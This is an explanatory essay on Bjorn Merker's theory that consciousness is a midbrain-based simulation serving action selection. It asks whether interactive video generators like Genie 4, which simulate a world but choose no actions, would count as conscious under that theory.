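# Merker's theory of consciousness and video generators that simulate a world but choose no actions

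## What Merker's theory says and what a video generator does

The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker holds that a conscious creature's brain produces a simulation, which the creature takes to be the world around it. In vertebrates, he says, this simulation is a continuously updated model of a body inside a world, arranged around a viewpoint in the head, and the animal uses it to decide what to do next.

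AI companies now build interactive video generators, which also produce a world laid out around a viewpoint. They draw a scene frame by frame and update it as someone moves through it. Google DeepMind announced one of these, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presents it as real-time world simulation with sound, physics and natural human motion. If the user turns left, the scene swings to the right, as it would for a person turning their head. But the user or another AI system decides to turn, not Genie 4.

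So the generator seems to have much of what Merker describes, but it does not choose actions, which is what he thinks the simulated world is for. It is not obvious what his theory implies about such a system. Merker published its main statements between 2005 and 2013, with animals in mind and before anyone had built a generator of this kind, so any answer has to come from what the theory requires for consciousness.

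### The medium of any experience

In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, Merker (2007) deliberately uses a minimal definition of consciousness as the "medium" of experience, the condition that any experience presupposes. Seeing a light, having a vague feeling, and beginning to feel an impulse to move all count. A creature can be conscious in this sense without knowing that it sees or having any idea of itself.

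Merker illustrates the range of consciousness with a four-step "scale of sentience" from Indian tradition. It begins with the bare "This." and ends with a thought about oneself as the one whom "this" affects. All four steps count as consciousness as Merker defines it. He points out that even people reflect on their own experience only intermittently, and they remain conscious in between. In *The efference cascade, consciousness, and its self*, Merker (2013) keeps this view and states that a self-image requires a first-person viewpoint, but not vice versa.

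Merker's definition of consciousness does not require a concept of oneself, so lacking one would not rule out consciousness in Genie 4, just as it would not in a frog.

Merker is just as firm that size and complexity do not matter in themselves. A box jellyfish has a nerve net with four semi-independent pacemakers, which let it steer flexibly when a stimulus reaches one side of its body more than the other. Merker sees no reason to think that the jellyfish experiences anything, because it lacks a specific arrangement in which particular domains of neural function are connected in particular ways. A modest nervous system with this arrangement would be conscious, though perhaps of very little, while a much larger one without it would not. Merker calls this an "architectonic" view, in contrast to "quantitative" views on which consciousness appears once a brain grows big or complex enough. By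 the same reasoning, whether a video generator is conscious depends on how its parts are arranged, not on how many parameters it has or how rich its pictures are.

Merker also argues that nervous systems could in principle become far more sophisticated than the jellyfish's and still work without any experience. Some evidently do have experience, and he takes this to suggest that consciousness has a function in the brains that have it. This step is weaker than the rest of his case, since a trait can be merely a by-product of something useful. It does explain why he looks for a task that consciousness might perform, and the task he settles on is the one a video generator leaves to its user.

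### From epilepsy surgery to the moving animal

The anatomical side of the theory goes back to the work of the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper, who treated severe epilepsy by removing parts of the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. They operated under local anaesthetic, so their patients stayed awake and could talk. Before cutting, they stimulated the exposed cortex electrically and spoke with the patient to find the areas they had to spare. Their 1954 book, *Epilepsy and the Functional Anatomy of the Human Brain*, drew on some 750 such operations. As Merker recounts, they were impressed that patients remained continuously conscious even while large pieces of cortex were being removed. Patients who had an entire hemisphere removed lost certain abilities and kinds of information but remained conscious.

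A second observation came from absence epilepsy, in which a person stops responding for a few seconds, stares blankly, and then carries on with no memory of the gap. The abnormal electrical activity begins in both hemispheres simultaneously. In all their operations, Penfield and Jasper accidentally set off every other kind of seizure by stimulating the cortex, but never the complete electrical pattern of this one. Jasper and another colleague could produce that pattern in cats by stimulating the midline of the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. Penfield and Jasper concluded that the brain's highest integration is completed in an upper brainstem system, on which both hemispheres converge, rather than in the cortex.

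Merker separates "higher" in cognitive sophistication from "higher" in control. Penfield and Jasper's claim was about control, and it sounds odd only if the two senses are confused. The cortex is higher in cognitive sophistication, but when strong fear, hunger or pain defeats a deliberate effort, an older and cruder mechanism has overruled it.

Each patient lost only part of the cortex, so the operations show that none of the removed regions was indispensable to consciousness, but not that a person could lose the whole cortex and stay conscious. Adults with massive damage to both hemispheres typically end up in a vegetative state, awake but with no sign of awareness. Merker replies that such damage also disrupts the many brainstem mechanisms that normally receive input from the cortex, so we cannot tell from the vegetative state whether the patient needed the cortex itself or those mechanisms.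 Penfield and Jasper denied that their brainstem system works alone. Merker goes further than they did, so he needs evidence from animals and children without a cortex.

The theory's other starting point is a problem caused by movement. When a person turns their head, the image of the room sweeps across the retina much as it would if the room were spinning. An animal that could not tell the two apart would keep reacting to its own movements. *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* (Vallortigara, 2021) describes one solution, in which the brain sends a copy of each movement command to its sensory structures, which can then distinguish the change the movement caused from a change in the world. The problem is worst for vision, because the eyes move in a head that also moves.

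In *The liabilities of mobility* (2005) Merker turned this into an argument about what consciousness is for. He observed that we experience a steady world in which to act, but not the many corrections by which the brain extracts that world from the shifting signals of eyes, ears and skin, or the thousands of muscle movements that carry out even a routine aim. Consciousness seems to come between the corrections and the movements, where the brain decides what to do. Merker inferred that consciousness arose as a solution to the logistics of decision-making in mobile animals with centralised brains, and that it must therefore be very old.

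The evidence is a pattern of inclusion and exclusion, which fits his conclusion well but doesn't prove it, since a stable picture of the world would also be useful for remembering places or recognising things. Still, the paper linked a stable world to an animal that makes choices, and the later theory depends on that link. A commentary on the paper, *Evolutionary pressures and a stable world for animals and robots*, discussed its implications for consciousness in artificial agents.

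### The theory in one paragraph

An animal has several needs but can do roughly one thing at a time. The best target depends partly on how its body is placed, and the best target and the best action both depend on which need is most pressing. The animal therefore does better if its brain settles needs, targets and actions together (Merker calls these three the "selection triangle"). For them to constrain one another, the brain has to bring them into a common space. Merker proposes that vertebrate brains do this with a simulation, the "reality space", in which a body sits inside a world and both are laid out around a single point in the simulated head, the ego-centre. Current needs bias the simulation, and it outputs premotor signals, which specify a movement before the motor nerves carry it out. We experience the simulated body and world as our body and the world. The ego-centre never appears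 in experience, because it is the point we experience things from. Merker places the basic version of this system in the upper brainstem, around the superior colliculus, a layered structure in the roof of the midbrain that combines the spatial senses and directs gaze. The cortex supplies richer contents. Merker wrote in 2007 that "the way this simulation is structured constitutes a conscious mode of function", so in his theory consciousness does not merely accompany the simulation.

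Many researchers do not accept this. *Merker's Midbrain-Centered Reality Space*, an overview of the theory from Closer to Truth, describes the persistent objection that an animal's organised behaviour, however well preserved, does not establish that the animal experiences anything. That objection concerns whether the theory is true, but we can work out what the theory implies about a video generator without deciding whether Merker is right.

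### World models and policies

AI researchers have a vocabulary that separates simulating a world from choosing what to do in it. A world model is a learned system that predicts what comes next from what came before and the actions taken. For a system that works in video, one can write it as

p(next frame | past frames, actions)

which reads: the probability of each possible next frame, given the frames so far and the actions so far. The part of an agent that chooses its actions is the policy:

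π(action | situation)

This is the probability that the agent takes each possible action, given the situation it is in. (The π is only a label and has nothing to do with circles.)

In a complete agent with a world to act in, the policy and the world model take turns. The policy produces an action, the world model produces the frame that follows, and the policy responds to that frame. Each can also exist without the other. A thermostat has a very simple policy, which is to switch the heating on below a set temperature, but it predicts nothing. An interactive video generator has a world model but no policy. Actions appear in its formula only to the right of the bar, as inputs, and the formula doesn't specify how likely any action is or which would be better.

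Google DeepMind demonstrated the separation with Genie 3, the predecessor of Genie 4. Genie 3 generates each frame from the earlier ones and the user's latest inputs (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025). The researchers replaced the user with SIMA, another Google DeepMind system, which is an agent built to carry out instructions in three-dimensional virtual settings. They gave SIMA a goal in each generated world, and SIMA pursued it by sending navigation actions to Genie 3. Genie 3 received the actions but not the goal, and it simulated what would follow from each move, whether or not the move was sensible.

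It is worth seeing why the word "interactive" matters here. An ordinary video generator produces a clip with nobody steering. To predict the next frame without knowing the action, it must in effect average over the things a person holding the camera might do:

p(next frame | past frames) = Σ p(next frame | past frames, action) × π(action | past frames)

where the sum runs over the possible actions. The π in this equation belongs to the people who filmed the training videos, so something of their habits of looking and walking gets mixed into the prediction. In an interactive generator the engineers have pulled the two factors apart. The system keeps the first, and whoever holds the controls supplies the second.

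Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that Google pairs Genie 4 with a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, when a prompt asks for a complex series of events. Gemini breaks the request into smaller steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and adjusts the steps if the user asks for something unplanned. So the product as a whole does contain something that determines what should happen next, but Gemini is a separate model, and it guides events in the scene towards what the user requested. Genie 4 also generates people who talk and react to what happens around them, so in a loose sense it determines what they do. But it predicts their movements as part of the scene, just as it predicts falling water, and this is not a choice about where the viewpoint should go.

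### Format and function

Does a video generator have the arrangement Merker describes, with a body inside a world around an implicit viewpoint? If it has all or much of that arrangement, does that count toward consciousness when the system does not use it to choose actions?

Here, "format" means the way the simulation is laid out, and "function" means its use in settling what to do next. This distinction is not Merker's own. In 2007 he combined the two in his principal claim, that the brain solves a decision problem with a simulation of a certain general form, and that the structure of this simulation constitutes a conscious mode of function. In 2013 he wrote that the nested layout of experience is "derived from the needs of action control". Closer to Truth treats this derivation of the format from a control problem as the theory's distinguishing feature. Merker had little reason to separate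 format from function, because they occur together in a healthy, active animal.

Merker's wording allows more than one answer. If the simulation is conscious because of its structure, then perhaps anything with that structure is conscious. But the structure he describes belongs to a simulation of a decision problem, and it is fair to doubt that a system with nothing to decide contains such a simulation, however similar the picture looks. The phrase "derived from" is also ambiguous. An ostrich's wing is still a wing even though the ostrich cannot fly and the shape of a wing derives from the needs of flight. The layout of a ballot paper derives from the needs of voting, but a sheet with the same layout is not a ballot if nobody is holding an election. Merker does not say whether the reality space is more like the wing or the ballot.

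## The vertebrate brain: a simulated world that serves choice

We can work out how far the reality space depends on its use by following the argument that led Merker to it in 2007. He begins with the wiring of the vertebrate brain, then turns to the decisions an animal has to make, and introduces consciousness only once he has identified a function for it.

### A narrow path from the forebrain to the muscles

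An animal moves when its motor neurons, the nerve cells whose fibres run to the muscles, fire. In vertebrates, none of these cells sits higher than the midbrain, so the forebrain, which includes the cortex, has to send signals down to influence movement. Whatever it contributes to behaviour, from a glance to a planned sentence, has to pass through a very narrow part of the brainstem just above the midbrain, which Merker calls the "synencephalic bottleneck". The forebrain also acts through hormones, but these are too slow to steer a movement.

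In 2013 Merker put the human neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, at 20 billion neurons, and wrote that it can affect behaviour only through about a hundred thousand motor neurons. Human performance is also surprisingly slow when measured as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes a survey by Zheng and Meister, who compared tasks as different as typing and remembering and found rates of around 10 bits per second throughout, equivalent to picking one of about a thousand equally likely options every second. The measure counts only differences that change the outcome, so it includes which key a typist presses but not how hard.

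This figure describes what people get done. It doesn't measure the flow of signals in the brainstem, and we can't use it to locate the narrowing in the brain. But it fits Merker's picture of a large amount of parallel activity that has to become a single sequence of acts.

Merker thinks the bottleneck is useful because something has to turn the parallel work of the cortex into a sequence. But the bottleneck need not be where the brain makes its decisions, since the cortex could make them and send down only the results. Merker uses the evolution of the upper brainstem to argue that this region does much of the deciding.

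In the ancestors of vertebrates, the front end of the nervous system consisted of the midbrain and the diencephalon (the region just in front of the midbrain, containing the thalamus and hypothalamus in humans). The lancelet, a small filter feeder, gives an idea of what these animals were like. They had a simple unpaired eye connected to cells that prepared movements and, as far as anyone knows, no sense of smell.

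Then eyes that form images evolved, and they brought difficulties that no other sense had. The eyes have to hold still relative to the world while the body moves, or the image blurs. Vertebrates use signals from the inner ear to turn the eyes against the movement of the head, and quick jumps to reset them. But once the eyes can turn in their sockets, a spot on the retina no longer corresponds to a fixed direction from the head, so a rustle and a flash from the same bush may reach the brain as unrelated positions. The brain has to realign the senses, and Merker identifies the superior colliculus as the early and lasting solution, since even jawless vertebrates have a version of it.

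Mobile eyes also let an animal sample its surroundings with little effort, provided that its current needs influenced where it looked. Merker thinks this is why the machinery for directing the eyes and regulating needs became linked in the same stretch of brain. When the forebrain expanded later, it sent fibres down into a system that already combined senses, needs and movements, and he sees no reason why that system should have lost its function. The function could instead have moved into the cortex as the cortex grew. The history alone cannot rule this out, so deciding between the two views depends largely on what the function is.

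### The selection triangle

Merker divides the problem of what to do next into three decisions. Motivational ranking orders current needs by urgency. Target selection determines which object or place to deal with next. Action selection determines which act to perform, given the body's current posture and movement.

Merker accepts that a brain could settle each of these separately, but the right answer to each depends on the others. A nearby waterhole is a poor target for an animal that has just drunk. A waterhole behind a running animal takes more effort to reach than one ahead of it, so the animal's current action affects which target it should choose.

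An invented example makes the dependence easier to see (the numbers are not Merker's). Suppose water and food are each worth 10 points to an animal, and it multiplies these by its thirst and its hunger. It then subtracts the cost of getting there, which is 1 point per metre plus 0.02 points per degree it has to turn:

score = 10 × need − (metres + 0.02 × degrees of turn)

The water is 3 metres away and 90° to the animal's right. The food is 1 metre away and 10° to its right. Reaching the water takes 3 + 1.8 = 4.8 points of effort, and reaching the food takes 1 + 0.2 = 1.2.

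| Situation | Water | Food | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirst 0.6, hunger 0.4 | 6 − 4.8 = 1.2 | 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 | Food |
| Thirst 0.8, hunger 0.2 | 8 − 4.8 = 3.2 | 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 | Water |
| Thirst 0.6, hunger 0.4, already facing the water | 6 − 3 = 3.0 | 4 − 2.6 = 1.4 | Water |

In the first row, the animal is thirstier than it is hungry, but it should still go for the food. If it ranked its needs first and only then looked for a target, it would go for the water and score 1.2 points instead of 2.8. In the second row, an animal that always took the easiest target would choose the food and score 0.8 instead of 3.2. In the last row, the needs and the positions of the food and water are the same as in the first, and only the animal's posture has changed. It has turned 90° to the right, so the water is straight ahead and the food is 80° to its left, which reverses the choice.

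The points in this example are a common currency, which is the term animal behaviour researchers use for a single measure into which an animal converts different motives so that it can trade them off. Merker takes the idea from earlier work on motivation and extends it to targets and bodily actions.

But a few lines of computer code could do this arithmetic without any simulated world, so the example supports the triangle but not yet the simulation. It leaves out where the metres and degrees come from. A brain starts with light on two retinas, pressure on the skin, vibrations in the ears and tension in the muscles. These signals arrive in different forms, and every movement the animal makes alters them. The brain has to infer the position of the water from them and work out which muscle commands would bring the body there. Merker proposes that a simulation of body and world puts the answers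 into the same spatial terms, so the brain can compare them directly with one another and with current needs.

Merker writes that the triangle gives a reason to have a centralised system, but not the details of the interface at its centre. Engineers have also found ways to control behaviour without such a system. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built machines from layers of simple controllers, designed to merge their senses very little and to have no central model of the world. When a commentator raised this work, Merker replied that his simulator would sit on top of such layers and add something closer to a bias than a command. An animal without the simulator could still choose, but less efficiently, and he said how much less was unknown.

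### A body inside a world

In Merker's definition, the simulation contains a mobile body, which is the domain of possible actions, inside a world, which is the domain of possible targets. The two share spatial coordinates, and the simulated world stays still when the animal moves. Motivation biases the simulation, and its premotor output controls how the animal turns its eyes, head and body towards things.

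He calls the simulation "analog", meaning that it is laid out spatially, like a model railway rather than a written timetable. Its purpose is to reflect the present state of the world, the body and its needs as accurately as the species can manage, not to imagine a future course of action or picture something absent. He thinks that imagination came later and depends on additional parts of the brain.

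According to Merker, when you reach for a cup, the cup you see and the arm you feel moving are both part of the simulated world. Your physical arm moves along with the simulated one, outside your experience.

The simulated world can be very simple. Merker supposes that in early vertebrates it was a two-dimensional map of directions, on which a possible target appeared as a patch of movement against a noisy background. Later additions made it more useful. For example, a frog catching prey can step around a barrier only because its tectum (the colliculus in non-mammals) receives extra input from the brain region just in front of the tectum. In mammals, the cortex adds depth and solid objects.

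#### What stays put when the head turns

Suppose you are facing a door, with a lamp 30° to the right of it, and you turn your head 30° to the right without moving your eyes in their sockets. Everything in the raw image shifts 30° to the left, so the lamp is now in the centre and the door is to the left. Yet you see the room stay where it was, and you feel your head turn inside it.

The geometry is a matter of adding two angles:

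direction in the room = direction from the head + direction of the head

Angles to the right are positive, and the head starts at 0°. The lamp is at 30° + 0° = 30° before the turn and at 0° + 30° = 30° after it. The door is at 0° + 0° = 0° before the turn and at −30° + 30° = 0° after it. For both objects, the change in the second term cancels the change in the first.

Now suppose that your head stays still and someone rotates the whole room 30° to the left around you. The image shifts exactly as before, but the second term remains 0°, so the lamp goes from 30° to 0° and you see it move. If the two shifts were identical, no detail in the image could distinguish the two cases. The brain can tell them apart using the copies of its motor commands, and also signals from the inner ear.

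In his 2013 paper, Merker describes another advantage of this layout. The angle between where you are looking and the lamp is also the angle you have to turn to face it, so a difference in position within the simulated world converts directly into a movement. This helps because we usually begin an action by turning our gaze. The eyes land on a cup before the hand gets there, and Merker compares the hand to something tied to the gaze by elastic.

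Turning also has simpler geometry than walking. If you rotate your head, the direction of everything, near or far, changes by the same angle. If you step one metre sideways, a lamp that was two metres straight ahead shifts by about 27°, while a tower 200 metres away shifts by less than a third of a degree. A brain that measures directions from a point close to the centre of its rotations can correct for those rotations without knowing how far away anything is. Merker describes this as a first approximation, since the eyes and the head don't turn around quite the same point.

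The simulated world can stay still even when the nerve activity representing it moves. Merker reports that the coordinate system in the brainstem appears to follow the eyes, so the spot of activity for the lamp would move across the map whenever the eyes moved. The brain has to track these shifts and compensate for them. Merker suggests that the colliculus does this with help from the inner ear and the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement.

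#### The point we look from

Directions in Merker's simulation start at the ego-centre, which is close to the eyes of the simulated body. He believes we occupy this position when we are conscious. We see the lamp from there, but the lamp doesn't see us, and Merker thinks this one-way relation is what makes something an experience for someone. We never experience the ego-centre itself, just as an eye cannot see itself, a comparison Merker borrows from Schopenhauer.

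Merker's ego-centre is only a position in a coordinate system, like the zero on a ruler, not a small observer in the head. We look through two eyes but have only one ego-centre. In experiments on where people see from, it lies behind the bridge of the nose.

From that point we seem to look out through a single empty opening in the front of the face. You can feel your forehead, nose and cheeks without a gap, but when you look, the upper part of your face is missing and the world appears in its place. Merker takes this as a sign that the body we experience is a simulation. He argues that if we really looked out from inside our heads, we would see the inside of the skull. In his account, the brain invents the opening to fit the world we see into the body we feel.

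We don't see our own eyes because light leaving them doesn't travel back into them, and any camera has the same gap in its view. The single viewpoint is harder to explain by the path of light, because there is no eye behind the bridge of the nose. This supports the idea that the brain constructs the viewpoint from what the two eyes supply. Many researchers would agree and still not accept that constructing a viewpoint makes a creature conscious.

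As further evidence, Merker notes that people can overlook large changes in a scene in front of them. He reasons that this would not happen if we saw the physical world directly. Electrically stimulating the right place in the colliculus can counter the effect. In a commentary published with Merker's paper, the neuroscientist Richard Krauzlis cautioned that these stimulation experiments concern attention, which is not the same as awareness, and that the effects of stimulation probably spread to connected areas of the cortex.

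### Where the parts are in the midbrain

Merker assigns the simulated world, in its basic form, to the superior colliculus. The upper layers map visual space, while cells in the deeper layers respond to sound and touch. *Emergent Aspects of the Integration of Sensory and Motor Functions* explains that the maps for these senses line up with one another and with a map of movements, so signals from a single event converge on one point of the movement map. A flash and a rustle from the same bush can then together turn the animal's gaze towards it.

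Information about needs comes from the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, which regulates functions such as feeding, defence, sex and parental care. It sends fibres to the middle and deep layers of the colliculus, some directly and others through the periaqueductal gray, which lies right beneath the colliculus and surrounds the fluid-filled channel through the midbrain. The periaqueductal gray organises emotional behaviour such as defence and the response to pain. Conscious patients have powerful emotional reactions when surgeons stimulate it.

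Information about actions comes through the substantia nigra. This is one of the output stations of the basal ganglia, a group of structures that help to select among possible movements. Its fibres end in the middle layers of the colliculus, where they interlock with the other inputs. So targets, needs and actions all have a route into the same small territory, and Merker proposes that the selection triangle operates there. The connections make this possible, but they don't show that the territory does the job he gives it. (By 2013 he had moved the experienced world to a different structure and left the colliculus with a role in selection.)

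He also suggests a final arbiter of what to do next, the zona incerta, an obscure region beneath the thalamus. By his count it connects with about 50 other structures, and its own parts inhibit one another, which would suit it to running a competition among them. He wonders whether it also provides the origin of the coordinate system, which would put the viewpoint and the decision in the same place. Merker says this is speculation, but it shows how closely he associated having a viewpoint with making a choice.

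Other research supports the view that the colliculus links sensing to movement across the vertebrates. *Multimodality in the Collicular Pathway* describes how the tectum of other vertebrates, like the colliculus of mammals, combines the senses and helps start movements. According to *Major remaining gaps in models of sensorimotor systems*, this system controls most purposeful movement in fish and amphibians. *Spatiotemporal interplay between multisensory excitation and recruited inhibition* studies it in the lamprey, the jawless fish Merker chose when he asked how simple a conscious creature might be. *Collicular circuits supporting the perceptual, motor and cognitive demands of ethological environments* argues that the colliculus links sensing to movement flexibly enough to have many of the characteristics of cognitive control. This research concerns how animals direct their movements and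 does not address whether they experience anything.

There is good evidence that the colliculus helps to choose targets as well as move the eyes. Krauzlis describes an experiment in which monkeys followed a moving target that first appeared on the side opposite to its direction of travel, so that a target moving left started on the right. This let the experimenters separate the choice of a target from the choice of a movement. When they stimulated the colliculus weakly, the monkeys tended to choose the target at the place corresponding to the stimulated site, whichever way their eyes then had to move. Krauzlis adds that the colliculus may be passing on choices made by other areas, since target selection involves a large network that includes the cortex.

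Tony Prescott and Mark Humphries, who build computer models of these circuits, disagreed with Merker about which structure is in charge. The basal ganglia constantly inhibit the colliculus, which cannot start an orienting movement until that inhibition is lifted. Prescott and Humphries concluded that the basal ganglia are the arbiter, and that the colliculus is one of many competitors for control of the body.

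Merker replied that he had introduced the triangle "as a mechanism of consciousness", not for selecting actions. In his scheme, the basal ganglia already select actions, and the triangle takes their output as one of its three inputs. It then adds a final bias, which makes the animal's turning and looking more efficient. This answers the objection but makes the theory harder to test. If an animal would still choose targets and actions without the triangle, watching it choose doesn't tell us whether it has one. We would have to measure how efficiently it chooses, and Merker gives no figure for the difference to expect.

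Collerton and Perry (2007) thought the link between actions, targets and motives deserved serious consideration, but they worried that Merker's definition of consciousness was so broad that almost every animal with a brain would meet it. They also pointed to other systems that might matter just as much, including those that release the chemical messenger acetylcholine in the brainstem and the base of the forebrain.

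Merker made one definite prediction, that no content of consciousness replaces another without involvement of the upper brainstem, even if the eyes stay still. He cited a brain-imaging study of an illusion that combines sight and sound. The stimuli were the same every time and people kept their eyes fixed, but activity in the colliculus correlated with whether they experienced the illusion. Two commentators, Watkins and Rees, responded with the case of a patient who could still detect spots of light in a visual field test, although a tumour had apparently disconnected the colliculus from the cortex. Merker conceded that this ran counter to his prediction. Because the test presents one spot at a time, he suggested that the upper brainstem may be necessary only when stimuli compete. That revision fits a theory about selection, but it means that in an adult with a cortex, some changes in experience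 may not need the midbrain system.

### When a need becomes a feeling

Merker had already asked in *The liabilities of mobility* why some of the brain's work enters experience while the rest goes unnoticed. His answer, based on the triangle, is that a bodily need enters experience when meeting it depends on what the animal does in the world.

His main example is breathing. As long as the gases in the blood stay within normal limits, the brain controls breathing automatically, and we can go for hours without being aware of it. If they go outside those limits, we feel a panicky sense of suffocation. By that point, continuing to breathe normally may not help, because something may be blocking the airway or the animal may be in a pit full of carbon dioxide. It has to find the obstruction or a way out, and move accordingly. Target selection and action selection are now relevant to breathing, so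 the need for air enters the triangle.

Breath control is an elementary function, and a creature needs no advanced thought to benefit from feeling that it is suffocating. The feeling is useful because a moment's hesitation could kill the creature.

But relevance to action cannot be the whole explanation. The alarm depends mostly on a build-up of carbon dioxide, so a person who breathes pure nitrogen can lose consciousness with little distress, even though getting out is just as urgent. The body has to detect a danger before it can make us feel it. Merker's principle explains which detectable needs are worth bringing into experience. Because it is about usefulness, it allows for dangers that evolution never equipped us to feel.

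Pain combines the parts of the triangle most tightly. It is urgent, calls for a defensive movement, and usually has a location on the body. Hunger and thirst also involve targets and actions, though less abruptly. Even vague discomfort in the gut can stop an animal from eating more of whatever caused it. For Merker, we experience motivational bias as feelings like these. Each feels different and inclines us to do something different, and together they make some parts of the simulated world matter more than others.

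### Needs and action in the definition

Merker's definition requires the simulation to be subject to motivational bias and to supply a premotor output, as well as to contain a body and a world in shared coordinates. A comparison between a brain and a video generator therefore has to cover motivation and premotor output as well as the spatial format of a body inside a world around a viewpoint.

In the example of the thirsty animal, the bias is the weights for thirst and hunger. Without them, the simulation could still contain the water, the food and the distance to each, but nothing in it would favour one over the other. The premotor output is the signal to turn 10° or 90° to the right. Without it, the animal could have a preference but no way to begin acting on it. The nested layout would remain without either, but the result would no longer meet Merker's 2007 definition.

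Even where Merker comes closest to saying that spatial layout is sufficient for consciousness, he has an animal with needs in mind. In his reply to the commentators, he says that nesting a body map within a world map around a shared origin is conscious "by virtue of that very arrangement itself", however crude its contents. But he adds in brackets in the same sentence that the ego-centre, body and world together serve efficient orienting for the fulfilment of needs. In the next sentence, he describes the "subject" of experience as the ego-centre under the influence of motivational bias.

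The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, another of the commentators, observed that the theory sounds like a hybrid, partly about what the simulation represents and partly about what it does. As he read it, a creature is conscious while its simulator is combining sensations and motivations to select targets and actions, and unconscious while the simulator is idle. Merker replied that, as far as he could tell, Piccinini had understood the main lines of the proposal.

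At the end of the same reply, Merker extends the theory to machines. He writes that "the format, and not the medium of its implementation" determines whether something is conscious, so a simulation in silicon could qualify. He suspects that any creature or device that got about in the world as efficiently as a vertebrate, with no more neural resources or their silicon equivalent, would have to contain a simulator of this kind and therefore be conscious. He describes the simulated body and world as "efficiency measures in action control for the fulfillment of needs", which is hard to apply to a system that controls no actions and has no needs.

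The definition does not require the animal to move. The simulation's output is a premotor signal, which comes before movement and can occur without it. An animal that has chosen the water and prepared to turn towards it has already met the requirement for output, whether or not its muscles respond.

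## Merker's 2013 account: the experienced world and the selector as separate structures

In 2007 Merker placed the simulated world and the choice of what to do next in the same small region of the midbrain. By 2013 he had assigned them to separate structures. In a book chapter, *From probabilities to percepts* (Merker, 2012), he proposed that a structure beneath the cortex holds the world we experience, and in his 2013 paper he placed the choice of where to look next in a different structure. If the two functions depend on separate parts of the brain, perhaps one could exist without the other.

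### From probabilities to one estimate

The light reaching an eye can't determine what is out there, since a small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image. Merker therefore thinks that the cortex works in probabilities, keeping several possibilities open and weighting each by how likely it is. But we see a cup in one definite place, so somewhere the brain has to turn its probabilities into a single, continuously updated account of present circumstances. Merker calls this account the global best estimate and proposes that it makes up the content of our sensory experience.

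A hypothetical example shows why a brain might wait until it has all the evidence before forming the estimate. Something moves in the dark, and an animal must work out whether it is to the left, straight ahead or to the right.

| Probability that it is | Left | Ahead | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| From sight | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| From hearing | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Sight × hearing | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
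| The same, scaled to add up to 1 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

Multiplying is correct if the two senses err independently and no location was more likely than another to begin with. The best joint answer is "ahead", which neither sense would have given alone. If the visual areas had passed on only their best estimate, "left", and the auditory areas only theirs, "right", the brain would have lost the information it needed to reach that answer.

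Merker argues that there are reasons for the cortex not to form final estimates within its own operations, so he looks for the final estimate in structures below it. The example doesn't show that the estimate forms there, because the evidence could be combined in some late area of the cortex. Merker also draws on anatomy. In every area of the cortex, large cells in the fifth layer send fibres down to deeper structures. These cells sample activity across the other layers, which suits them to sending out a summary of the area's completed processing.

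Estimating where something is differs from deciding whether to turn towards it. The two are easy to confuse because both reduce many possibilities to one, and Merker still treated them as closely linked in 2012. In the online discussion of a talk he gave that year (*The Brain's Need for Sensory Consciousness*, Merker 2012), he described the ego-centre as "little more than a geometric perspective point", but with a winner-takes-all decision mechanism. He called it a part of the reality model, his term for the simulated body and world. The selector was therefore still inside the simulated world, at its origin.

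Merker also wrote in the summary of the talk that nothing has to be added to the estimate to make it conscious, because its contents are conscious as a direct consequence of the format they need. But he tied that format to the task of supplying a global estimate in the short interval between one eye movement and the next. A commentator objected that a camera has a perspective too, and that a perspective is conscious because someone feels it. Merker agreed that explaining why animals experience anything is very difficult, and presented his work on the structure of perception as a step towards an explanation. His claim about format is therefore a hypothesis he hoped to support, not something he had shown.

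### Room for a world in the thalamus

A small structure might be able to hold everything we experience, because a final estimate takes much less room than the probabilities behind it. For example, ten yes-or-no features can combine in 1,024 ways. A complete table of probabilities needs an entry for each combination, while the estimate needs only ten answers. The neocortex has 20 billion neurons, about 200,000 for every motor neuron that turns their output into movement, so the brain has to discard most of what the cortex computes before it acts.

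Merker cites a calculation that about 164,000 picture elements are enough to render everything one eye sees, in monochrome, as sharply as a person can see it. That is roughly a 405 by 405 square, or less than a fifth of the pixels in a 1280 by 720 video frame. So few are enough because our sight is sharp only near the centre of gaze. Allowing for the other senses and the rest of visual experience, Merker extrapolates to a few million neurons. The human superior colliculus has about five million, based on scaling up from the macaque, and parts of the thalamus also have enough. Since several structures pass this rough check on capacity, it can't establish which of them, if any, holds the estimate.

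Merker rules out the colliculus on other grounds. Its cells respond to coloured patches but do not distinguish hues, and they lose the information about edge orientation that the visual cortex sends them. The evidence about depth is less clear. The cells register where something is much better than what it looks like, whereas we experience a world of coloured, solid objects. So he turns to the structures that receive fibres from the colliculus, which are mostly in the thalamus.

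The structure he is looking for must exchange signals with high-level cortical areas for several senses. It must also produce an estimate in the few hundred milliseconds between gaze shifts, so its parts must influence one another directly. Most of the thalamus has too few internal connections for this, but the dorsal pulvinar, the upper part of a large nucleus at the back of the thalamus, is an exception. Some of its inhibitory cells have unusually long fibres, which branch across the interleaved slabs where different cortical areas make their connections.

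Merker suggests that these cells let the inputs constrain one another until they fit together, much as crossing answers in a crossword have to agree. The fibres reach beyond their immediate neighbours but not across the whole structure. He thinks this wiring suits the pulvinar to reconciling evidence and makes it unlikely to work as a winner-take-all mechanism, in which the strongest option suppresses all the others.

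Some recordings fit the proposal. Cells in the pulvinar track whether an animal is aware of a stimulus more selectively than the cortical visual areas tested in the same way, and their activity correlates with confidence in sensory judgements. Merker also cites an experiment in which temporarily inactivating the pulvinar disrupted the selection of action plans. We would expect this if choices draw on the estimate, but it would also happen if the pulvinar did some of the choosing, which would blur his division of labour. He acknowledges that the evidence doesn't prove his conjecture and that the wiring details are missing.

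Worden, Bennett and Neacsu (2021), in *The Thalamus as a Blackboard for Perception and Planning*, also consider the suggestion that different cortical modules share their computations in the thalamus. A shared blackboard could be useful without being conscious, so this supports the pulvinar's role in combining information more than its role in experience.

### The part of the world behind your head

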